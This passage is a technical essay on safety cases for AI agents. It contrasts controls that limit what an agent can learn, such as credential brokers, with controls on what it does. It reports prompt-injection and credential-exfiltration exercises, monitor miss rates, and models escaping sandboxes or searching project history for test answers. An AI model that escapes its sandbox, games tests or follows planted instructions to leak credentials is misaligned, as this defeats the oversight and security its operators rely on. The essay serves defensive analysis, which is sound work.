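# Confidentiality controls and behavioral controls in safety cases for AI agents

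## What a safety case is, and the two kinds of safeguard

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a shell, a browser or a payment service, over many steps. Organizations that run agents use two broad kinds of safeguard. Confidentiality controls limit what the agent can learn, for example by keeping passwords where it cannot read them. Behavioral controls limit what the agent does, for example by using a firewall to drop its connections to unknown servers or by training the model to decline certain requests. Before giving an agent important work, an organization may also write a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety cases take evidence from both kinds of safeguard, and they go wrong when they treat evidence about what the agent cannot learn as evidence about what it cannot do.

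### Agents and tool calls

The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) from NIST, the US standards agency, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools to take actions at its own discretion. A language model alone only produces text, so it needs the scaffolding to carry out actions such as deleting a file or sending a payment.

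That happens through a tool call. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of its documentation for the Claude models, describes the steps. A programmer gives the model a list of tools, with each tool's name and a description of its inputs. When the model needs a tool, it writes a structured request containing the tool's name and the arguments. The programmer's application (or, for some tools, Anthropic's servers), not the model, performs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then either requests another tool or stops. It may stop because it has a final answer, has reached a length limit, or refuses the task.

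The model therefore sees only the tool descriptions and the results that come back, not the code behind the tools. Its requests can affect the outside world only through ordinary software, which can block them. A safeguard can thus control what information reaches the model or what happens to its requests. Developers can also retrain the model so that it writes different requests.

In practice, the software often blocks very little. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) observes that coding agents typically inherit all of their user's authority over files, credentials and network connections, and then read untrusted text as if it were harmless data.

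### Claims, evidence and the warrant between them

Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power wrote safety cases long before anyone wrote one for AI. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain that a safety case usually consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, such as that a model cannot perform some harmful task. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as test results or operating records. An argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. Large claims rest on smaller ones, so the case forms a tree with evidence at the leaves.

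This reference focuses on one part of the argument, the warrant, which is the reason a piece of evidence supports a claim. Writers often leave it unstated because it seems obvious. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) write out their warrants in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, which drafts a safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months, where unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The draft allots half of this risk, 1 in 20,000, to harms that involve human malice, and 1 in 40,000 each to honest mistakes by the agent and to scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of aims the company does not share.

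The arithmetic works only if every possible harm belongs to exactly one branch. The RobotCorp case lists this condition separately as a warrant, alongside a defeater, which is a specific doubt that, if true, breaks a step in a safety case. The defeater here is that nobody has yet tried the sorting rule on harms with mixed causes. The draft also included a warrant, taken from a Google DeepMind safety case, that oversight works as well on AI systems as it does on people. Barrett and colleagues withdrew it because it lacked evidence and because AI systems differ from people in speed and volume of output.

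How can a reviewer tell whether a warrant is sound? Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, propose a test that is more demanding than asking whether the evidence fits the claim. Evidence must also discriminate between the claim and its opposite. One way to express this is a measure due to Kemeny and Oppenheim. Write P(e given c) for the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e given not-c) for the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The weight of the evidence is then:

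(P(e given c) − P(e given not-c)) ÷ (P(e given c) + P(e given not-c))

If a test result would turn up nine times in ten when the claim is true and one time in ten when it is false, its weight is 0.8, which is strong. If it would turn up nine times in ten either way, its weight is zero, however carefully the testers worked. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a program that decides whether software has passed its tests. Its makers checked it thoroughly, but against the previous version of the software, so the check gives no information about any requirements that have changed since then. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers into the formula and think a rough judgment of high or low is enough.

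An undercutting defeater is a reason that evidence does not justify a claim, even if the evidence is accurate, whereas a rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. When a safety case offers secrecy as proof of good behavior, the defeater is undercutting. It is easy to overlook because a reviewer who checks the evidence will find it in order. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a proposal for recording such doubts, gives a mismatch between the scope of the evidence and the claim as an example. Under the rule in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a claim counts as unsupported while a defeater against it remains open, and so does every claim above it in the tree of claims, including the top one.

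### Where the harm comes from

A safety case also has to state which harms it covers. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account of the company's agents, sorts risks by whether they come from a user who misuses the agent, a model that misbehaves, or an outside attacker.

Misuse can look like ordinary work. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives a hypothetical example of an agent that installs security patches. A malicious insider asks it to patch every machine and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has permission to write anywhere in the file system, even though the insider has no authority over those logs.

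A model misbehaves when it takes a harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox, a restricted computing environment, to finish a task, and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. In Anthropic's experience, stronger models make fewer plain errors but are better at finding ways around restrictions, including ways nobody thought to forbid.

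Outsiders typically attack an agent through prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads so that it follows someone else's instructions. This is possible because the tool loop returns the result of each tool call to the same conversation that holds the user's request, and both are text. If an agent opens a web page or project documentation that contains instructions, the model has to recognize that they are not from its user. When it fails to, it acts with the user's full authority. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that is led to misuse authority it legitimately holds. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that a fixed permission applies equally to an action the developer wanted and to one that planted text triggered, so permissions alone do not solve the problem.

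These sources can overlap. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving a coding agent instructions that looked routine but included sending cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The company's defenses inside the model compare actions with what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction. NIST's notice on agents uses a different classification, which separates adversarial data, models with deliberate backdoors, and uncompromised models that pursue the wrong objective. It does not cover people who use agents to mount cyberattacks.

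A safety case should allow for the possibility that a safeguard works against one source but fails against another. For example, training a model to distrust strangers' instructions does little when a trusted colleague passes those instructions on.

### Limits on learning and limits on action

A confidentiality control is a safeguard that limits what an agent can learn, while a behavioral control limits what it does or what effects its actions have.

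In computer security, "confidentiality" names a goal and has a broader meaning than it does in this report. The most common definition in NIST's *confidentiality* glossary entry is "preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure." Access and disclosure are different events. Suppose an agent has to read customer records to do its job, and a filter on outgoing traffic stops it from posting them to a public website. The filter serves confidentiality in NIST's sense, but under the definitions here it is a behavioral control, because the agent has already learned everything in the records and the filter only limits what it can send.

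A confidentiality control can also have a behavioral aim. For example, a company may hide a password from an agent to stop it from logging in to a system. This works only if the agent needs to know the password to log in. Safeguards are therefore best sorted by what they limit rather than by their designers' aims.

Behavioral controls can be enforced limits or trained dispositions. An enforced limit applies from outside the model and holds whatever the model tries. For example, a model cannot send a file from a server that has no network connection. A trained disposition is a learned tendency within the model, such as refusing, and it holds only with some probability. Anthropic draws the same line between the agent's environment, where it sets hard boundaries, and the model, where training and instructions shape only what the agent "tends to do." It reports that on a benchmark of resistance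 to prompt injection, roughly 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, one of its earlier models. Attackers who could adapt and try a hundred times succeeded around 5 to 6% of the time. That is a good result, but a safety case cannot treat this resistance as a guarantee, especially where an attacker can keep trying.

A written rule is also weaker than it looks, because it works only if the agent complies. The RobotCorp case claims that the agent has no access to the safety case itself, or to the people and process that review it. Barrett and colleagues attach the defeater that the company currently keeps the agent out by policy rather than by mechanism, so forbidden use might go undetected. Until someone builds the mechanism, the claim depends on the agent's disposition to follow the policy.

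Enforced limits have different weaknesses. They work only if engineers have built them correctly, and only for what they cover. Anthropic found that the standard isolation software in its products held up, but a filter it had written itself let data through.

The table sorts the five safeguards that come up most often in safety cases for agents. It describes each one working as intended.

| Safeguard | Does it limit what the agent can learn? | Does it limit what the agent does? | Kind |
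|---|---|---|---|
| Secret isolation: keeping passwords, keys and tokens where the agent cannot read them | Yes, it withholds the secret itself | Not directly; other software may still use the secret at the agent's request | Confidentiality control |
| Sandbox: a restricted environment for the agent's code | Yes, it hides files outside the boundary | Yes, it restricts what the code can change and contact | MIXED: both kinds, with enforced limits on action |
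| Allow-list: a list of permitted destinations, tools or commands, with everything else blocked | Sometimes; the agent cannot read from a blocked source | Yes, it blocks unlisted actions | MIXED: mainly an enforced limit on action |
| Monitor: a program or person that reviews the agent's actions or reasoning | No | Only if it can block an action or stop the agent in time | MIXED: behavioral and outside the model, but it misses some actions |
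| Refusal: the model declines a request | No | Yes, with some probability | Behavioral control, a trained disposition |

The mixed entries need the most care in a safety case because readers can easily mistake a true statement about one half for a statement about the whole. A sandbox can protect the computer it runs on, but *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* points out that the agent can still misuse a remote service through credentials it properly holds. Allow-lists apply the principle that access should be denied by default, which *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* traces to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. How much they protect depends on what an agent can do at the listed destinations. Monitors fit the scheme least well. A monitor that only records events doesn't limit actions as they happen, and one that can block actions will still miss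 some. Anthropic's automatic reviewer of coding actions, for example, lets through about 17% of those in which the agent oversteps its task.

Secret isolation has the simplest row in the table, which is part of its appeal as evidence. It does not depend on the model behaving well. In Anthropic's example, credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether through a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker. Few claims about AI agents are as firm, but this one covers only credentials.

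### The release agent

The following sections use one example. A company makes software that updates automatically on customers' computers, and it uses an agent to release new versions. The agent collects the approved changes, builds the program, runs the tests and publishes the result on the company's update server. Customers' computers install an update only if it carries the company's digital signature.

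A company digitally signs its software with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018) explains that a valid signature establishes who controlled the code at the time of signing and that nobody has modified it since. The signature does not confirm that the code is safe or of good quality, as HARICA, a certification authority, tells its customers.

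Anyone who obtained the private key could sign software in the company's name, so the company does not give it to the agent. The key is kept by a broker, a program that holds a secret and uses it on the agent's behalf. When a release is ready, the agent makes a tool call that passes the finished file to the broker, which signs the file and returns it. The key never enters the model's conversation or the computer on which the agent's code runs, so the agent cannot print it in a log, copy it, or be tricked into giving it to an outsider.

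Suppose the company writes a safety case whose top claim is that the agent will not cause a harmful release to reach the public. The evidence is a configuration record showing that only the broker can use the key directly, and a report from testers who spent weeks trying to extract the key through the agent and failed. The evidence is accurate and the testers were competent.

Cooper and colleagues list "theft of private signing key" and "signing of unauthorized or malicious code" as separate threats to a signing system. Besides guarding the key, they write, the signer should verify who submitted the code and whether that person had authority to request a signature, and may need approval from two or more trusted people. It is unclear from the description of the release agent whether its broker makes either check or requires such approval.

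Harmful software has carried genuine digital signatures before. In 2020, attackers put a backdoor into updates from SolarWinds, a maker of network management software. According to Microsoft's *Customer guidance on recent nation state cyber attacks* (2020), the attackers compromised the company's internal build or distribution systems, and the altered library was signed with SolarWinds' own certificate. Google Cloud dates the signed updates to March through May of that year. Microsoft had little information at the time about how the attackers got in.

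A case from May 2026 is closer to automated release, but it is a less clear example because a secret also leaked. Attackers published 84 malicious packages under the identity of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and each package carried a valid cryptographic statement of where it came from. SLSA's *Mini Shai Hulud* (2026), an analysis from a software supply-chain security project, explains that these statements correctly named TanStack's own repository and release process. The leaked secret was a login token, which the attackers had taken from the build machine's memory.

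In the release agent's case, no secret leaks. If all its releases are harmless, the record of the key will almost certainly be clean. By Bloomfield and Rushby's test, the record's weight as evidence that the public is safe then depends on the chance that it would look just as clean if a harmful release had gone out.

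## When keeping a secret also prevents an action

The release agent's signing key could stay secret whether its releases were good or harmful, because revealing nothing and damaging nothing are separate properties. Two very small programs show the difference. Suppose a computer holds a folder of files and a secret number, and someone is watching the screen.

- Program A deletes every file in the folder and prints "done".
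- Program B prints the secret number and stops.

Program A deletes the files but prints the same word whatever the secret number is, so someone watching its output learns nothing about the number. Program B reveals the number but leaves every file in place. A program that only prints "done" neither reveals the number nor deletes files, and a program that does both is just as easy to write. Since all four combinations are possible, keeping the number secret does not imply leaving the files in place, or the reverse. Even a mathematical proof that a program keeps the number secret does not show whether it deletes the files.

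Keeping a secret sometimes also prevents an action, and we can state exactly when it does. The conditions depend on what the confidentiality property and the behavioral property each mean, and on what would count as evidence against each.

### What a single run can refute

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave the standard definition of keeping a secret, which they called noninterference. They modeled a computer as a machine that takes commands from several users and shows each user some output. In later terminology, "high" users handle secrets and "low" users should not learn them. The high users do not interfere with the low users if nothing they do affects what the low users see. To apply the definition, take any sequence of commands, delete the ones that came from high users, and run the machine again from the start. Then, for every sequence and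 every low user:

output after the full sequence = output after the sequence without the high commands

If we treat the secret itself as a high input, noninterference means that what an observer sees does not depend on the secret. Program A has this property and Program B lacks it.

When a company hides a key from an agent, the agent is the low user, and it sees the results of its tool calls. The release agent's setup fails the strict definition because the broker returns a signature that depends on the key. A login page also fails, because it must respond differently to right and wrong passwords. Working systems usually have to let some visible output depend on the secret, so engineers often settle for limiting how much an observer can learn about it.

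Rules about actions have a different form. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied mechanisms that monitor a program step by step and stop it before it breaks a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. Such a mechanism has information only about the current run so far, not about what the program would have done with other inputs. Schneider showed that it can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties, a narrower term than "safety" in "safety case".

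A safety property is a rule that some "bad thing" never happens, such as "Never delete a customer's file." Whether a run breaks the rule depends only on that run. A violation occurs after finitely many steps, and nothing later can undo it. "Every customer eventually receives the security update" is not a safety property, because an update that has not arrived yet could still arrive later. Some safety properties cannot be enforced. Schneider's example is a limit on how many seconds anyone may wait for a resource, which a monitor cannot enforce because it cannot stop the clock.

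No single run can violate noninterference on its own, because whether a run is acceptable depends on whether a matching run without the secret inputs would have looked the same. Noninterference is therefore a hyperproperty rather than a safety property. Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term in *Hyperproperties* (2009). An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, and a system satisfies it if all its runs are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, each represented by the set of all its possible runs.

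Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with no rule for which it chooses. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the rule that possible outputs must not depend on the secret. In some runs it outputs the secret bit itself, but such a run does not show that the program breaks the rule, because the same output could have appeared if the bit had been different. A deterministic program always responds to the same inputs in the same way, so two runs with the same visible inputs and different visible outputs show that it violates noninterference.

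Showing that a log depends on a secret requires comparing it with the log a different secret would have produced, but the reviewer doesn't always need a second run to do this. If a company's 128-bit access token appears in an agent's log, that one log is enough. A log that did not depend on the token would contain that exact string by chance with a probability of about 1 in 2^128, so the reviewer can be confident that a different token would have produced a different log. With a one-bit secret, a match could easily be chance, so the reviewer has to carry out the second run.

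The two kinds of claim therefore need different tests. To test the claim that an agent never deletes customer files, testers run the agent in many situations, and a single deletion refutes the claim. To test whether a key reaches the agent, they run the same task with two different keys and compare everything the agent can see. Clarkson and Schneider proved a general version of this method. If some number of runs, k, is always enough to expose a violation, engineers can treat k copies of the system running side by side as one larger system, and the hyperproperty becomes an ordinary safety property of it.

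A reviewer sometimes needs to examine more than two runs to detect a leak. Clarkson and Schneider describe a secret split into k shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. If each run outputs one share, a reviewer who examines fewer than k runs will find nothing wrong. An agent that keeps notes between sessions could collect a secret this way.

An AI model's output is usually partly random, so two runs of an agent can differ even with the same key. A difference between two runs therefore does not show a leak. Clarkson and Schneider's definition for systems with randomness requires every visible outcome to have the same probability whatever the secret is. Testing this means running the agent many times with each key and comparing the results statistically.

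Some claims about behavior also concern many runs at once. Clarkson and Schneider point out that one slow run does not refute the claim that a system's mean response time, over all its runs, is below one second. Similarly, the top claim in the RobotCorp safety case sets a limit on the probability of harm, so a single disaster would be strong evidence against the claim but would not contradict it. Claims about trained dispositions also concern many runs. By contrast, an enforced limit can support the claim that something never happens, which a single counterexample would refute.

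Schneider observes that restricting a system to fewer possible runs can never break a safety property. It can break secrecy, because if the program that outputs 0, 1 or the secret bit loses its first two options, it always outputs the secret. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* similarly warns that when software is built in stages, methods that preserve safety properties at each stage tend not to preserve security properties. So if a new restriction on an agent only removes possible runs, earlier results about forbidden actions remain valid, but earlier results about secrecy need checking again. The results about forbidden actions may need checking too, because an AI agent may respond to a block by trying something that it would not have tried before.

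### Disclosure and integrity

Security engineers argued about a similar confusion decades before AI agents existed. In the 1970s, David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed a model for military computers that hold documents at several classification levels. To prevent disclosure, the model stops users from reading documents above their clearance and stops programs working with secret material from writing to less classified files. The basic model even lets a user with low clearance write to a top-secret file, because doing so reveals no secrets.

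Kenneth Biba reversed these rules in 1977 to protect integrity, meaning the correctness of data rather than its secrecy. The levels in his model stand for trustworthiness. A program cannot read data less trustworthy than itself or write to data more trustworthy than itself. For example, a payroll program could not take figures from an unchecked web form. Designers of some AI agent systems now label data similarly.

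The US Department of Defense nevertheless built the Orange Book, its criteria for evaluating secure computers, mainly around preventing disclosure. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that businesses care most about preventing fraud and error in their records, which controls on disclosure do not achieve. They also thought that ranking people and data by level, as Biba did, was not enough. A company may trust an invoice clerk and a payments clerk equally and still not want either of them to do both jobs.

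Their alternative is to control which changes can be made. People can change important data only through approved procedures, each of which takes the data from one valid state to another. The system keeps a list of who may run which procedure on which data. Whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. A procedure that accepts unchecked input must convert every possible input into valid data or reject it.

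For the release agent, the broker's signing program would be such a procedure, and the finished file would be its unchecked input. Under Clark and Wilson's rules, the company would have to show that the program responds correctly to every file the agent might submit, and list who may have which files signed. Keeping the key secret does not help with either task.

Clark and Wilson's paper soon led to a workshop, held in October 1987 and recorded in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. The workshop's sponsors included the National Computer Security Center, which was responsible for the Orange Book. Clark and Wilson expected governments and businesses to need both protection against disclosure and protection of integrity, but they rejected the assumption that mechanisms for one would also provide the other. Research on disclosure still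 had lasting value. SRI, where Goguen and Meseguer worked, describes noninterference as a successful foundation for military systems with several levels of classification.

### Four conditions and a bound

Many actions depend on knowing a secret. Moore (1980), in *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, uses the example of a locked safe. Almost anyone can physically turn the dial through the right sequence, so in one sense almost anyone can open the safe. AI planning programs of the time likewise treated a goal as achievable whenever some physically possible action would bring it about. Moore pointed out that a person who does not know the combination does not know which movements to make.

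For the same reason, withholding a password can stop an AI agent from entering an account. Secrecy prevents a harm when four conditions hold:

1. The harm requires the secret, so the system being protected turns away anyone who does not present it.
2. The agent cannot guess the secret.
3. Nobody who holds the secret uses it on the agent's behalf to cause the harm.
4. The agent has no other route to the same harm.

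In practice each condition holds only to some degree, and the secret might also leak. The chance of harm over the period that a safety case covers is therefore better written as a bound:

P(harm) ≤ P(leak) + n × 2^(−H) + P(use through a broker) + P(other route)

Here n is the number of guesses the agent can make, and H is the min-entropy of the secret in bits, which measures how hard the secret is to guess. The broker term covers people as well as programs and counts only uses of the secret that cause the harm. If the first condition fails, for instance because a server accepts unsigned files, the failure counts as another route.

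The bound holds because the harm can happen only if the agent learned the secret, guessed it, had someone else use it, or caused the harm without it. The chance that at least one of these happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, even if the events are not independent. When they overlap, the sum overstates the risk, which is acceptable in an upper bound.

The guessing term comes from the definition of min-entropy. If p is the probability of the most likely value of the secret, then H = −log₂ p, so p = 2^(−H). No guess can succeed with probability greater than p, so n different guesses succeed with probability at most n × p. Smith (2011) surveys the resulting theory, which measures uncertainty by how vulnerable a secret is to being guessed in one try.

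| Secret | Min-entropy | Guesses | Chance of guessing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 128-bit token | 128 bits | 1,000,000 | about 3 in 10^33 |
| The same token after 108 of its bits leak | 20 bits | 1,000,000 | about 95% |
| Random four-digit PIN | about 13.3 bits | 100 | 1% |
| Random four-digit PIN with no limit on attempts | about 13.3 bits | 10,000 | 100% |

Guessing the secret in the first row is practically impossible. The second row shows that min-entropy must be measured after accounting for what the agent has already seen, because a partial leak can expose most of a secret's digits and leave few enough that the agent could find the rest by search.

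The two PIN rows differ only in the number of attempts, which secrecy alone does not limit. The system has to enforce a limit on the agent's actions by locking the account after 100 wrong entries. Without that lock, an agent making ten attempts a second would try every four-digit PIN in under 17 minutes. The secrecy of a short code therefore depends on a behavioral control, and a safety case that relies on the code needs evidence that the lock works.

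The word "random" in the table matters too. If one employee in ten chooses 1234, a single guess at an employee's PIN succeeds 10% of the time, even though there are 10,000 possible codes. Shannon entropy, the more familiar measure, can hide this weakness because it averages over all values. Suppose a token keeps its factory default half the time and is a random 128-bit string otherwise. Its Shannon entropy is about 65 bits, but its min-entropy is 1 bit, because an attacker who tries the default first succeeds half the time.

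Averages can also mislead about leaks. For example, two programs could each hold a random 1,024-bit secret. The first prints the whole secret if it is divisible by eight and otherwise prints the number 1. The second always prints the last 129 bits. On average they reveal almost the same amount, 128 and 129 bits. But someone who sees the first program's output has at least a one in eight chance of naming the whole secret, while someone who sees the second's still has to guess 895 bits. For agents, a rare complete leak is usually more dangerous than a consistent partial one.

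With a strong token, guessing rarely accounts for most of the total risk. The leak term comes from tests and engineering arguments, which cannot show a probability anywhere near as low as 1 in 10^33. If 300 independent, representative runs produce no leak, the usual statistical rule puts the leak rate below about 1% per run, with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 1 in 20,000, the share of the risk that the RobotCorp case allots to human malice, would take about 60,000 runs without a leak. An argument from design, such as that the key never enters the agent's computer, can support a lower estimate than sampling can, if the description of the design is correct.

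The release agent's case depends on the last two terms. Its testers have good evidence that the leak term is small, and the key is too long to guess. But if the broker signs any file the agent submits, the chance of a harmful release through the broker is the chance that the agent submits a harmful file. Nothing about the key limits that chance, so the company could set this term no lower than 1, which makes the whole bound useless. A harmful release may still be unlikely, but the evidence about the key cannot show that it is.

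The same evidence does support the narrower claim that the agent cannot obtain a valid signature without going through the broker. Forging a signature requires the key, which is infeasible to guess. Signing through the broker does not violate this claim, so the broker term disappears. The remaining risks are a leak and other routes, such as an old copy of the key or a forgotten second signing service. If the company can rule these out, every signature must pass through the broker, where the company could add checks on the files themselves.

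### What an agent must know in order to act

Moore's safe illustrates a general connection between knowledge and action, which Moses (2016) formalizes in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* as the knowledge of preconditions principle. Under this principle, if a condition must be true whenever an agent performs an action, then the agent must know the condition is true whenever it performs that action.

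Moses illustrates this with a cash machine that pays out only to customers whose accounts hold enough money. If the machine loses its connection to the bank, it has to turn away Alice, who has plenty of money, because it cannot distinguish her from a customer whose account is empty. To follow the bank's rule about account balances, the machine needs information about a customer's balance before it pays.

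An agent's local state is all the information it can use when choosing what to do. In the sense used here, the agent "knows" a fact if the fact is true in every possible situation in which its local state would be the same. Even a lamp's switch in the off position "knows" that the lamp is not lit, so the principle assumes nothing about minds. Like noninterference, the principle depends on comparing what happens in one run with what could have happened in others.

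To prove this, suppose an agent performs the action without knowing that the condition is true. Then there is another possible situation where the agent has the same local state but the condition is false. If the local state alone determines whether the agent acts, it also acts in that situation, which contradicts the assumption that the condition is true whenever it acts.

Suppose the action is entering a code into a lock, and an agent only ever enters the correct code. By the principle, the agent has to know that the code is correct. An agent kept from knowing the code therefore has no strategy that ensures it always enters the right code and never enters a wrong one. It could still guess correctly, so the bound must include a term for guessing.

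Zamir and Moses (2020), in *Probably Approximately Knowing*, extend the idea to agents that act partly at random or succeed only some of the time. They prove that an agent's expected degree of belief in a condition when it acts equals the probability that the condition is true when it acts. Belief here means the probability the agent's information supports, not what it reports. For an agent making one guess at a random four-digit PIN, both numbers are 1 in 10,000. They also prove that if the condition has to be true with probability 1 − ε² when the agent acts, then with probability at least 1 − ε its degree of belief will be at least 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, an agent that enters the correct code 99% of the time has to be at least 90% confident at least 90% of the times it acts. So an agent whose information never supports much confidence about the code cannot have a high success rate.

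These results apply only when the action requires information that the agent does not have. An agent that already has permission to delete a folder needs no secret to delete it, and the release agent can publish a file without knowing whether it is harmful.

By the same principle, a confidentiality control can make harmful behavior more likely when it withholds information that the agent needs to act well. Suppose the company requires that a release go out only if its tests passed. Whatever decides to publish then has to know that the tests passed. If the company hid the test results from the agent and no other program checked them, the agent, like the disconnected cash machine, could only refuse every release or publish some without knowing whether they met the rule.

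### Reading is also an action

Someone might object that the distinction between confidentiality and behavioral controls is artificial. An agent learns things through actions such as opening files, running searches and requesting web pages, so a control that keeps a file secret by stopping the agent from opening it also limits what the agent does. If so, every confidentiality control is also a behavioral control.

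The objection is correct about the mechanism. One of Schneider's main examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The rule treats reading as an event like any other, and a monitor can enforce it by recording whether a read has happened. "The agent never opens the key file" is also a safety property, and a single run in which the agent opens the file refutes it.

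The claim that the agent never learns the key differs from the claim that it never opens the file containing the key. The agent could find the key in an error message, a colleague's note or a forgotten copy of the file. It could also open the file and find only encrypted text. Schneider notes that step-by-step mechanisms meant to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter rule. Such a rule may forbid harmless reads, and it guarantees secrecy only if it covers every path by which the secret could reach the agent. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden. There may likewise be many ways to read a secret, including hidden ones.

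Even if reading counts as an action, blocking it does not block other actions. An agent that cannot open the key file can still delete the files next to it. The inference from "cannot read" to "cannot cause this harm" still holds only if the four conditions are met.

Moore's account helps separate an action's effect on what the agent knows from its effect on the world. Reading a safe's combination on a piece of paper gives a person knowledge but leaves the safe locked, while dialing the combination opens it. Some actions have both effects, and even a failed attempt to change the world can provide information. For example, an agent that enters a wrong PIN fails to open the door but can rule out that PIN. The two effects therefore don't sort actions into separate groups, but a claim in a safety case can still specify which effect it rules out.

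The objection can also start from the opposite side, by describing every action as a flow of information. In Goguen and Meseguer's first example, if the commands that create, write, modify and delete a file do not interfere with a certain user, nobody can use them to change what that user reads from the file. Noninterference here limits behavior. A similar rule could require that the release agent not interfere with the company's customers, but it would be far too strict, because the agent's job is to change the software they receive.

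This example shows that the same mathematics can describe both kinds of control. However, secret isolation restricts what flows from the key to the agent, while the public's safety depends on what flows from the agent to the customers. Evidence that the first flow is closed is informative about the second only if the second requires the key.

In some cases the harm is the agent learning something, so to address that harm a safety case needs only evidence about what the agent can learn. For example, a hospital may promise its patients that no AI system will read their psychiatric notes. If the notes never reach the agent in any form, the hospital has kept that promise.

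## Keeping passwords and keys away from the agent

Agents often need to use credentials that secret isolation keeps from them, so most designs put a broker between the agent and the service. The broker works well against credential theft, but how well it prevents misuse depends on what else it checks.

### A brokered request, step by step

Suppose an agent has to comment on a bug report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

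1. The agent writes a tool call that contains the comment and a label for the stored credential, such as "github-main". The label gives no access by itself.
2. The broker checks the request against its rules, which may cover the destination, the type of request, its size and how often the agent may call.
3. The broker adds the secret to the request.
4. The broker sends the request to GitHub, which treats it like any other request from that account.
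5. The broker returns GitHub's reply to the agent, ideally after removing any credentials in it.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a security design for AI agents in healthcare that runs a broker like this in a separate container beside each agent. An audit of the agents had found credentials scattered across settings files, some of which any program on the machine could read. With the broker, the agent's container holds no credentials.

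The agent sees whether the request worked and what the service replied, but never the credential itself. It can still do anything that the broker's rules and the credential's permissions both allow. If the GitHub credential also permits deleting projects and the broker has no rule against it, the agent can delete them. An attacker who takes over the agent gets the same powers for as long as the takeover lasts.

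### What isolation prevents

In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, a coding agent sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The agent ran on an employee's computer, where it could read the credentials file and reach the network. Its instructions came from a prompt that a researcher had emailed to the employee. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same instructions would also have sent the credentials.

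The theft required both reading the file and sending its contents out. Keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach would have prevented this particular theft even if the agent had followed every instruction, so its compliance rate of 24 in 25 would not have mattered. Blocking the outgoing connection would also have worked, but such a block has to cover every route out of the computer.

Isolation protects only the credentials that someone has moved out of the agent's reach, and an agent may find others elsewhere, as OpenAI's agents have done. It also doesn't prevent misuse of the credentials it protects. A similar email could have told the agent to use them through a broker, for example to delete stored data, which the agent could do without seeing them.

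Many leaks involve no attacker. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code for agents. It found credential leaks in 520 of 17,022 skills, as cited by Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026) in *SUDP*. Information exposure accounted for 80.5% of the vulnerable skills, because agent software captures whatever a program prints and adds it to the model's conversation. Keeping keys out of a program prevents it from leaking them this way.

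In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a broker made by their own company, Corvic AI. They ran code in the company's environment for agents and fixed the expected result of each of 16 probes in advance. GitHub accepted a request from the code as coming from an authenticated user, although the code held no credential. The researchers also found no credential in the program's settings, common file locations or the request it had prepared. They then contacted three websites that repeat back whatever they receive. The replies did not contain the credential, so the broker had not attached it to requests for those sites.

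All 16 probes gave the expected result, which is good evidence that the broker worked as designed in those conditions. But 16 probes are too few to estimate a failure rate, and they did not cover redirected requests or a compromised destination. A connection to another service failed because the broker put the key in the wrong part of the request. No secret leaked, but the agent could not do its work.

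Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats before and after adding the broker, multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. The score fell from 25 to 4 for users pasting secrets into a prompt, from 25 to 12 for prompt injection, and only from 20 to 15 for credentials with excessive permissions. The scores are the researchers' judgments rather than measurements, but the small drop for excessive permissions makes sense because hiding a token does not reduce its permissions.

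### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the case that gave this problem its name. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, the compiler (a program that translates code into a form the computer can run) kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory. The company therefore gave the compiler permission to write to files in that directory, which also held the billing records.

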